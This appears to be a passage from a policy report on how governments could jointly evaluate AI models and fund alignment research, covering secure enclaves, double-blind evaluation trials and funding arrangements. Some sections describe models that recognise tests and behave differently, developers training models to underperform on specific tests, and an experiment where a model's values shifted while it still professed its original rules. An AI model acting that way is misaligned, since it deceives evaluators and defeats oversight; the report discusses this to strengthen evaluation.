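Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, and by that distinction the three Network tests and the Singaporean-Korean test are collaboration. In each, people from several institutes worked on one experiment and needed each other's results to draw conclusions. Writing the best-practice document was also joint work, but each institute will apply it on its own, which is coordination.

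The statement by the 21 countries is coordination, like the Seoul Ministerial Statement before it. The American-Chinese dialogue is also coordination, even if the November meeting went ahead as planned, because its purpose was to talk. Both governments would need to operate the incident channel, but it remains a shared intention until they agree on what to report. Britain and Canada have agreed to exchange information and may later run joint tests. Japan and South Korea have compared methods and announced nothing further. The British institute's early testing of American models is joint work, but with companies rather than another government.

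Hardly any of this testing would count as a joint mission. In the second test, which covered ten languages, there would have been no answers for anyone to review without Singapore, but the work could have continued without any one of the members that depended on it. If Kenya had dropped out, for example, the others would have lost the Kiswahili results but kept those for the other nine languages.

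## Which arrangements could carry over to joint AI evaluation

NISAR's engineers placed the boundary between the American and Indian equipment where little had to cross it. An AI evaluation seems to come with such a boundary ready-made, because a tester sends a model questions and gets answers back. Anyone who hopes that governments can test AI together can build an argument on this:

- An evaluation has a narrow interface, with questions going in and answers coming out.
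- So the model and the test can stay with different owners.
- So states that are unequal, or that distrust each other, can share the result without sharing the technology.

The argument works well for a fixed list of questions and two friendly governments. It is weaker when the tests are more ambitious or the partners trust each other less.

### How much has to cross

If partners share only the number of questions a model got right on a 400-question test, that number has 401 possible values and carries at most about 9 bits of information, as much as nine yes-or-no answers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 8 trillion bits at one byte each. Nobody could rebuild the model from its score, just as nobody could rebuild NASA's radar from a map of soil moisture.

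Tests of AI agents have to cover both the model and its harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Partners who test an agent therefore have to agree on the harness too, and whoever owns a good one may want to keep it private.

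Other tests require access to a model's internals. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as measuring a model's internal activity, or changing that activity to see how the model's behaviour changes. Companies let some outsiders work with the weights for high-stakes tests, but these are mostly people with close ties to the companies.

Testers also reveal their prompting techniques through the wording of their questions. Researchers found that adding the instruction to "think step by step" made models much better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A tester who uses a new technique of this kind reveals it to the model's owner, unless the owner can't see the questions.

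### One model and one secret test

Suppose a company in State A owns one of the world's strongest models. State B has no such model, but it has good biologists and linguists. The biologists have written 300 questions about the difficult steps in growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen, and the linguists have added 100 requests for help with fraud in the national language. B keeps all 400 secret because the biology questions would show an attacker which problems to solve, and a model trained on any of the 400 would score too well.

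The company could give B the model's weights. B could then run the model on its own computers and ask it anything without A seeing the questions. But B could also remove the model's safeguards and keep a copy permanently. Even if B did neither, someone could steal the weights from B. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

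The company could instead let B query the model over the internet. It would keep the weights but receive every question in readable form. It could promise not to store the questions, but B could not check. Even if nobody cheats, a stray copy can end up in the next model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

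The two states could also test the model inside a secure enclave, which is protected computing hardware that lets the test run without either owner seeing the other's secret.

| | Weights handed over | Query access | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A learns about the test | only what B reports | every question | the general method and, if B agrees, the score |
| What B learns about the model | everything | its answers | its answers or only its score, as agreed |
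| What A has to trust | B's good faith and security, for as long as the model matters | that B won't train a model of its own on the answers | the makers and operators of the hardware |
| What B has to trust | that A sent its real model | A's promise about storage, and its word on which model answered | the makers and operators of the hardware, and A's word that these are the weights it sells |
| Whether B can safely reuse the questions | yes | doubtful | yes |

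The enclave leaves both sides with the fewest worries. B still needs to see the answers to its biology questions, because only a biologist can tell whether a plausible recipe would work in a laboratory. But A gives up far less by sharing a few hundred answers than it would by sharing the weights.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes another option, in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the test and runs the test on the model. Between states, the third party could be a laboratory in a neutral country. Because it would hold both sides' secrets, it would need better security than either of them. A secure hardware enclave does the same job without any staff who could see the model or the test.

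### How an enclave keeps both secrets

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has five main steps.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and vouches publicly for a matching key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. Whenever the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything in its memory. The company that runs the data centre cannot read what is inside.
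3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on, and send in nothing unless the two match.
4. Both sides upload their files in encrypted form. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved.
5. The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen and then shuts down.

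The code under review may itself contain trade secrets. As in black-box delivery, either side can therefore black out parts of its code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The scheme rests on the assumption that the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator will not collude against the people using it.

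### What the trials found

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data its owners keep private, tried this in 2024 with Britain's institute and staff from Anthropic. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied questions from a public biology dataset. Once both were in the enclave, the run took under two hours. It used only five rows of the dataset, and neither side had secrets at stake, so the trial mainly showed that a government and a company could agree on the procedure.

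A trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google could not see the questions, and the testers could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied one set of questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and graded the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the questions for a second test, about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

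The trial had several weaknesses, which Trask and colleagues point out themselves:

- Some of Google's code relied on private components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI could not inspect everything and accepted that.
- The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and a Google service checked and signed the fingerprint. A tester who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust Google.
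- Everything ran on a single graphics chip. The strongest models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and would need many chips with encrypted connections between them.

Outsiders are not given Gemini's scores, so they can judge the secrecy of the test but not its quality. Encryption uses less than 5 percent of the computing power. Legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, much as paperwork was for NASA.

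The trial was still an advance, because a government institute from a country without a leading developer tested a company's private model without showing the company the questions. So in modest question-and-answer tests, the developer can keep its model private while the evaluator keeps its questions private.

Rivals have less reason for confidence, because the trial depended on the American companies Intel, NVIDIA and Google. A Chinese institute would have to consider whether the US government could order those companies to work against it. Its engineers could not settle the question by inspecting an Intel chip's innermost software, because Intel does not publish it.

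### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues reached a ranking that does not fit the argument. They identified four risks when geopolitical rivals work together on AI safety. The joint work might improve what models can do and so make AI more dangerous everywhere, an effect known as capability spillover. It might help a country's rival more than the country itself. It might expose secrets from other fields, such as weak points in a country's digital networks. And it might let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

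They then considered four areas of work. Verification means ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared software and computers, and evaluations are the tests themselves. The table summarizes their discussion.

| | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
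|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes AI more dangerous everywhere | unlikely in most cases | very unlikely, since they write down what people already know | possible, because general tools also speed up ordinary AI work | unlikely, though a hard test can become a target |
| Helps the rival more | avoidable if partners check only agreed facts | minimal | possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | serious for methods that draw out a model's best performance |
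| Exposes other secrets | possible when inspectors enter a data centre | little, if partners avoid sensitive detail | possible when it builds on national systems | high for hacking, low for bias |
| Allows deliberate harm | hidden back doors | no direct route, though states may bend standards their way | misuse of computers, hidden back doors | low for shared questions, higher for access to models |

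Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. This conflicts with the argument from narrow interfaces, which suggests starting with evaluation. Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a model's hacking skills contains its writers' own knowledge of hacking. The scores can also guide a rival's engineers who are trying to build a model with those skills.

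Defenders of the argument can reply that most of this danger comes from sharing the test, which nobody does in an enclave. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with private testing, but they wrote before the trial with Google's model. They also don't think rivals need to avoid the harder areas altogether.

Bucknall and colleagues favour work on verification mechanisms and protocols. An enclave is a verification mechanism, and the rules for using it are a protocol. Rival states could therefore build the enclave and agree on the rules together, while each writes its own tests in private. To guard against back doors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws.

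### Repeating the test and freezing the method

The evidence for the Higgs boson became convincing once ATLAS and CMS had both found it independently. Such replication takes far fewer resources in AI testing than in physics, since a second set of questions requires only some months of experts' time. Singapore and South Korea have already tested AI agents this way.

The teams would have to allow for chance. If each writes 400 questions and the model gets about half of them right, chance alone can move each score by 5 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between the two scores by 7. One team's questions may also be harder than the other's. To check for this, both teams could run the same open-weight model on their tests. If the model being evaluated scores 10 points lower on one test and the open-weight model does too, the gap comes from the questions.

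Replicating an evaluation doesn't help if the model behaves better because it has detected that it is being tested. Two teams will record the same good behaviour and become more confident in a wrong result.

An enclave makes blind analysis easier to enforce. Both sides approve the test code before it runs, and any later change would alter the fingerprint, so a tester cannot quietly adjust the scoring after seeing the answers. But errors like the one behind Singapore's first maths score in the Network's tests would also be locked in. Partners can catch many such errors beforehand by practising on a mock model, which OpenMined's software lets the owner supply.

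### What a state without a model can bring

State B's linguists know how fraudsters in their country talk, and A's company cannot easily buy that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages for this reason. Singapore's private questions are a working example.

Enclaves also reduce the need for computers, which seems to have held back Kenya's institute. One side launches and pays for the enclave, and the other can connect from an ordinary online notebook. The paying side's only special power is to switch the enclave off. A country in Kenya's position could run its own test on a leading model and grade the answers itself, instead of sending its questions to Singapore.

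But the company can release its model whether or not B has tested it, so B has little bargaining power unless something depends on the result, such as permission to sell the model in B's market. Skill does earn some access. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Britain's institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. But Anthropic remained free to refuse access later, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* recounts that it left the British institute out of testing before the release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, although American organisations had access.

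### Companies own the models

Since governments don't own the leading models, they need a company's consent or a law to test them. Anthropic's terms for METR are an example of what a company will accept voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that the two sides defined beforehand, but it decides what belongs in those categories. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks.

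Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, the company lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

A difficult case under the terms arose in November, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full version.

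Pip White, Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

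The same kind of rule had caused little trouble a few months earlier. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, the evaluators could state that, apart from exceptions they noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But a rule that limits redactions to certain categories can still allow important passages to be removed.

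The space station's rule for marked drawings works better here, because the receiving partner still gets the sensitive data. Byrne asks for much the same. A joint evaluation could adopt the station's rule by letting each participating institute read the redacted passages in confidence. Someone other than the company could decide which passages qualify for redaction.

Governments can copy the existing solution for willing companies. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. Only a law would help with unwilling companies, and the strongest companies are subject to American or Chinese law. Six employees of an American nonprofit are also easier to admit than six officials of a foreign government.

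### New models every few months

NISAR's partners could spend a decade on one satellite, but if a test agreement takes as long as NASA's approvals, the model's successor may be released before the agreement is ready. The testing itself can be quick. Britain's AI Security Institute published its warning about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos within a week.

A standing framework agreement like NASA's would fix most of this. It would cover the legal terms, the enclave software and the reporting rules, and the partners could use the same arrangement for each new model. Because B's questions would stay secret, B could reuse them to track how the models change. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will one day take as little effort as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

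Governments have started work on the common rules. A British minister told Parliament on 3 December that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of developers and data owners, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

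### Models that notice the test

A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only during that test. Keeping the test questions secret makes this much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes attaching devices to AI chips to prove that a test ran on the right model, so B would not have to take A's word about the weights.

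Neither measure helps if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which it can do without having seen the questions. More realistic tests help a little. Testers could also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, and an enclave could in principle run this check without showing them the weights, if the company approved the code. But no method yet gives testers good grounds for saying that a model would behave the same way in real use. Neither the history of joint missions nor better secrecy between the partners offers a remedy.

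A joint test of what a model can do is more useful than a joint test of how it tends to behave. A model that gives working instructions is certainly able to give them, but one that refuses may have done so only because it detected that it was being tested.

### Results that are dangerous to share

Joint missions can publish soil moisture maps without harming anyone, but publishing AI evaluation results could be dangerous. Suppose State B finds that State A's model correctly answers 240 of B's 300 biology questions. The company that developed the model would need details to fix it, and those details would reveal some of B's questions. Other governments would need a warning, but a public announcement would tell terrorists which model to use.

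The partners can share different parts of the results with different audiences. The company could receive a sample of the worst answers, and allied institutes could receive the full scores under a notice like the space station's. The public could learn only whether the model passed a threshold the partners had set in advance, which would give an attacker little help.

A verdict without supporting evidence is also of little use to scientists. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well is safe or has only learned to do well on the tests. CEPA reports that governments also do not want to depend on companies'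 own claims or on classified American assessments.

Her objection is strongest for tests of a model's tendencies, where the methods are in dispute and the questions are rarely dangerous. Partners can publish those tests almost in full. The objection is weaker for tests related to biological weapons, since biologists broadly agree on which steps are difficult. For those tests, the partners could publish the method and some harmless questions of similar difficulty, and let a second institute repeat the secret part.

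## Which arrangements could carry over to joint alignment research

India could use the American reflector on NISAR without learning how to make one. Alignment research, by contrast, produces methods for training or checking AI models, which partners can't use without knowing them. If two governments jointly find a better way to make a model honest, both will know it, and neither can take that knowledge away from the other if they fall out.

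A state might still try to deliver such a method as a black box. Suppose a company in State A has a secret way of training models not to deceive their users, and State B wants to use it on its own model. The company could offer to do the training, but B would have to hand over its weights. An enclave could in principle hold both the weights and the secret training code. But B would then be using a model altered by a rival's hidden code, and it would be right to worry about back doors. The company would worry too, because B's engineers could compare the model before and after training and work out part of the method.

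Knowledge also spreads further than the people who share it intend. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. Such American ventures also significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Both countries gained, and nobody could have predicted which would gain more.

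### How a safety method made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of capability spillover, in which safety work also makes models more capable.

Engineers start with a model that has only learned to continue text. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The engineers use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers. The gap between two scores should predict how often people prefer one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, people should choose each answer half the time. If one score is a point higher, they should choose that answer about 73 percent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent. Finally, the engineers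 adjust the original model so that its answers score highly. They penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to find strange answers that happen to score highly.

The procedure works for any preference people have, and people like helpful answers as well as harmless ones. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Though it knew no more than GPT-3, the smaller model was better at doing what people asked, which is also what customers pay for.

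Later work clarifies the link between safety and commercial value. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational alignment technique of the current era, and all the leading companies use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that they would want it even if they didn't care about catastrophic risks, because it makes products more helpful and less likely to insult people. Engineers have also adapted RLHF to purposes that have little to do with safety. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes a variant that developers use to improve a model's mathematics, in which an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies answers, replaces the reward model.

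Some newer safety training combines safety and helpfulness in one reward, as in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A model trained this way should answer a borderline question with general guidance and leave out the dangerous details, where an older model might have refused. A government could not share the safety part of this method with a rival and withhold the helpfulness part.

Spillover can also help people who want to misuse AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give whoever controls a model more precise control over what it does. It proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of this risk. Some researchers already include a warning, as in the ethics statement of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which acknowledges that progress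 in alignment could make it easier to develop capable models that people might misuse. Partners in a joint programme could write such an assessment before they start a project, when they can still decide to do the work separately or not at all.

RLHF is an extreme case, however. A large part of alignment research shows where training methods fail, which helps a rival much less than the methods themselves would.

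### Four premises for a CERN for AI

People who propose a "CERN for AI" usually want governments to fund an international laboratory that researches AI, or AI safety in particular. The case for modelling it on CERN has four premises:

- The research costs more than any one state will pay.
- Its results have little military or commercial value.
- The members can therefore publish everything.
- They all want the same answer.

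Particle physics meets these conditions well. The Large Hadron Collider cost billions of dollars, the Higgs boson has no commercial use, and physicists in every country want to know its mass.

Most current alignment research costs much less than these joint scientific missions. The largest international fund for it, the Alignment Project, has awarded £27 million, less than 3 percent of what CERN's members pay in a year. Any rich country could afford that alone. Experiments on models as large as the leading companies' would cost far more, but those companies already own the computers and the models. CERN can study particles without a company's permission, but Chatham House expects that a CERN for AI would not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them.

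*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) argues that companies have little commercial reason to look for unexpected risks, so governments have to pay for that research. This argument fits work on remote or long-term dangers, but not all alignment research. Methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which make a model do what its owner wants, are worth money to companies, and armies would want them too.

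A joint laboratory could publish its alignment research, as universities and nonprofits already do with most of theirs. But companies know most about how the leading models are trained, and a duty to publish like CERN's would make them reluctant to tell the laboratory's staff anything they did not want competitors to read.

Governments disagree about what an AI system should value, as the differences between Chinese and Western definitions of AI risk show, but they can still share an interest in whether a training method works. A recent experiment is a good example because it treated two opposing sets of values in the same way.

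*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which engineers give a model many documents about the principles it should follow before training it to act as an assistant. The researchers invented a world where the model assigns ships to trade routes. One copy of the model read about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

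The researchers next tested the copies on cases where the motives conflicted. The first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time, so the reading had worked. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13 and 46 percent.

The copy that had switched to profit could still describe the charter and endorsed its rules about as often as before, so talking to it did not reveal the change. The method also generalised weakly. When the later training covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter.

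A government can want to know all this regardless of its views on charters or profits. The experiment would be as useful to a Chinese developer who wanted a model to respect Chinese law as to a European developer who wanted a model to respect privacy.

Alignment research therefore only partly meets the CERN premises. Testing training methods fits best, because it has modest commercial value and researchers can publish the results. But many small teams can do this work, so it doesn't need an expensive central laboratory.

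### A laboratory, a company or a panel

Several supporters of a central laboratory care more about independence than about cost. According to Chatham House, the computer scientist Gary Marcus thinks it could take safety research further than any one firm or nation can. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued that it would offer a controlled setting without the profit motive. Holger Hoos, a professor of computer science, hopes it could become a "beacon" for researchers who don't want to work for a technology company.

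A joint safety laboratory would need its own data centre and privileged access to AI companies' best models and training data. Chatham House warns that safety researchers might end up further from the companies whose models they study, that a central body holding many firms' models would be a security risk, and that big technology firms might come to dominate it. It considers the laboratory a credible way to advance targeted parts of safety research, but says it could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

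*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) sets out a smaller plan, drawn up at Stanford University, for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The institute would have a laboratory at an American university, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor. Member governments would fund it jointly and negotiate its values, security rules and research agenda in a founding agreement. An American commission on AI and national security had recommended such an institute in 2021.

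The Stanford group wanted the institute to pool money, data and skills. The group cited a study of ten countries and regions in which papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This is weak evidence that cooperation improves research, since the best scientists find foreign partners more easily. The group also wanted the institute to strengthen American leadership and show that technology built on democratic values could succeed. Only like-minded countries could join, which would make it easier to agree on what AI should do but would exclude China.

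*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on a precedent in which the results were valuable. It concerns a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Alignment research would be only one part of such a project.

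The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to all inventions and technical data. Their companies also won contracts in proportion to each member's investment, if their price and quality were competitive.

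Votes depended on each member's expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. After a 60-day deadlock on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The first satellite flew in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. A new agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent from 1973.

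Intelsat is a better model than CERN for sharing valuable knowledge, because its members acknowledged that the results had value and agreed in advance how to divide them. A small investor had few votes but could read the same technical documents as the United States. Access to such documents would matter more than votes to a country that wants to learn how to align its own models.

But the United States had unusual reasons to be generous with Intelsat. It wanted to beat the Soviet Union to a global system and win over developing countries, and it needed ground stations on foreign soil. American AI companies can already sell their services abroad without sharing how those services work. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is a better model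 than CERN. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, so Intelsat offers a precedent for sharing among friendly states but little guidance on sharing with a rival.

Frazier expects a CERN for AI to fail. In his view, CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions, and particle physics differs from AI research, which is spread over many places. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which regularly assesses climate research. Such a panel would need less money and could build on existing work. But Frazier also argues that research on AI risks needs large and stable public funding, which a review panel would not provide.

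Governments have acted mainly on the IPCC idea. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence as the IPCC does, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. By December 2026, no group of governments had founded a CERN for AI safety, the Stanford institute or an Intelsat for AGI.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a simpler arrangement, in which partners pool money and the researchers stay where they are. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The Canadian AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities and British research agencies supported it from the start. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian AI safety institute joined later and helped raise the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

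These are significant sums for a small field. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But the British research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to a single safety programme.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first call attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They received between £50,000 and £1 million each, and some also got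 computing time and advice from the institute's scientists.

The institute gives three examples:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget.
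- Physicists at Stanford are developing a way of training models whose outcome is easier to predict.

The Stanford project will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, a safety fund will have helped advance AI capabilities. The project could still qualify for funding, since predictable training would be valuable for safety, but a fund whose members include rivals would have to decide in advance whether to accept such work.

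The Alignment Project does not depend on any single partner. If one of the 60 teams fails, the others can carry on, and if a funder leaves, the project loses only that funder's money. It is therefore not a joint mission as NISAR was. It could start quickly because it needed no treaty, and the first grants followed within seven months of its launch.

A one-off fund can also stop quickly. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. CERN bills its member states every year, so their physicists can plan a ten-year experiment. A one-off fund gives doctoral students who want to study alignment no such assurance.

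Company funding raises doubts about the research's independence. Frazier warns that people may distrust risk research by researchers with industry ties, and AI companies are paying for studies that could embarrass them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board while his nonprofit receives a grant, so the fund needs firm rules on who may judge which proposals. The ship experiment, which the Project helped to fund, is somewhat reassuring. It found serious weaknesses in a prominent alignment method, and the researchers published them in full. This is only one case, but having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a result.

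### Models that everyone can download

Open-weight models already give alignment researchers the shared instrument that a joint laboratory would need. Each team can download exactly the same model, study its internals, retrain it and let others repeat the work. Teams don't need to negotiate utilisation shares, because one team's use doesn't reduce another's.

Baines and colleagues combined Google models, the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, and training data from an American open-source project. They did so without any agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

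Open-weight models are weaker than the best private ones, but the gap seems to be shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as private models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Hacking is only one ability, but findings on open-weight models should apply to many models that people are still using.

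Some alignment problems may appear only in the strongest systems, and private models may have been trained differently. Baines and colleagues based their experiment on what companies have made public about the method and warn that real practice may differ. More openness from companies would help, and a joint programme could ask for it as a condition of membership.

Companies also decide whether to keep publishing weights. If the leading Chinese developers stopped, researchers would still have the old models but would soon fall further behind. Publishing weights also helps attackers remove a model's safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes some of its models, offers researchers up to 50,000 dollars in computing credits to study such problems (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project would test whether training can improve a model's defensive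 hacking skills more than its offensive ones.

### Sharing a computer

Free models are of limited use to a team that can't afford to run them. In the ship experiment, the smallest model, with about 4 billion parameters, behaved the same however many documents it read. A team that could afford only that model would have concluded that the method had no effect. Both its effect and its weakness appeared only in models with 12 to 110 billion parameters.

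Britain's AI Security Institute gives some outside alignment researchers access to Isambard-AI, a large public computer for AI research at the University of Bristol. Geodesic Research, a small nonprofit, used it for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) and says the work would not have been possible without this access. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) credits Isambard in similar terms. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, but few charities could pay for experiments of this size.

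A joint alignment project could borrow from both the space station and CERN. The partners would have to ration computing hours, as the station's partners ration astronauts' time, so fixed shares would protect small members. The results could still be open to everyone, as at CERN. A state could also contribute its share in computing hours. Because companies rent out computing at known prices, the partners could value these hours more easily than ESA and NASA could value two modules and a launch.

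The country that hosts the computer could still cut others off, as Britain could with Isambard. Partners could reduce this risk by linking machines in several countries, as the collider experiments do with their 170 computing centres. This would make training a single large model somewhat less efficient, because the chips work best close together, but many alignment experiments are small enough to run at one site.

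### What American and Chinese law allows

A computer shared with China would run into American export controls. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

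Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in American export law, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2022. Isambard has more than 5,400 chips of similar power, so about a seventh of them would reach the threshold.

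Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. It could therefore complicate a joint computing centre in Singapore, one of the most active testers of AI models, even if no Chinese researcher used the centre.

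The rule would still allow some joint computing, because small experiments would stay below the threshold and a government could apply for a licence for larger ones. The rule refers to Chinese companies, so lawyers would have to work out whether it covers a Chinese university. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. A large alignment experiment can look much like this kind of training from the outside, because both involve training a big model on many chips.

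The same rule removed an American control on model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced private models, but the government never enforced it. Companies still have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights at home.

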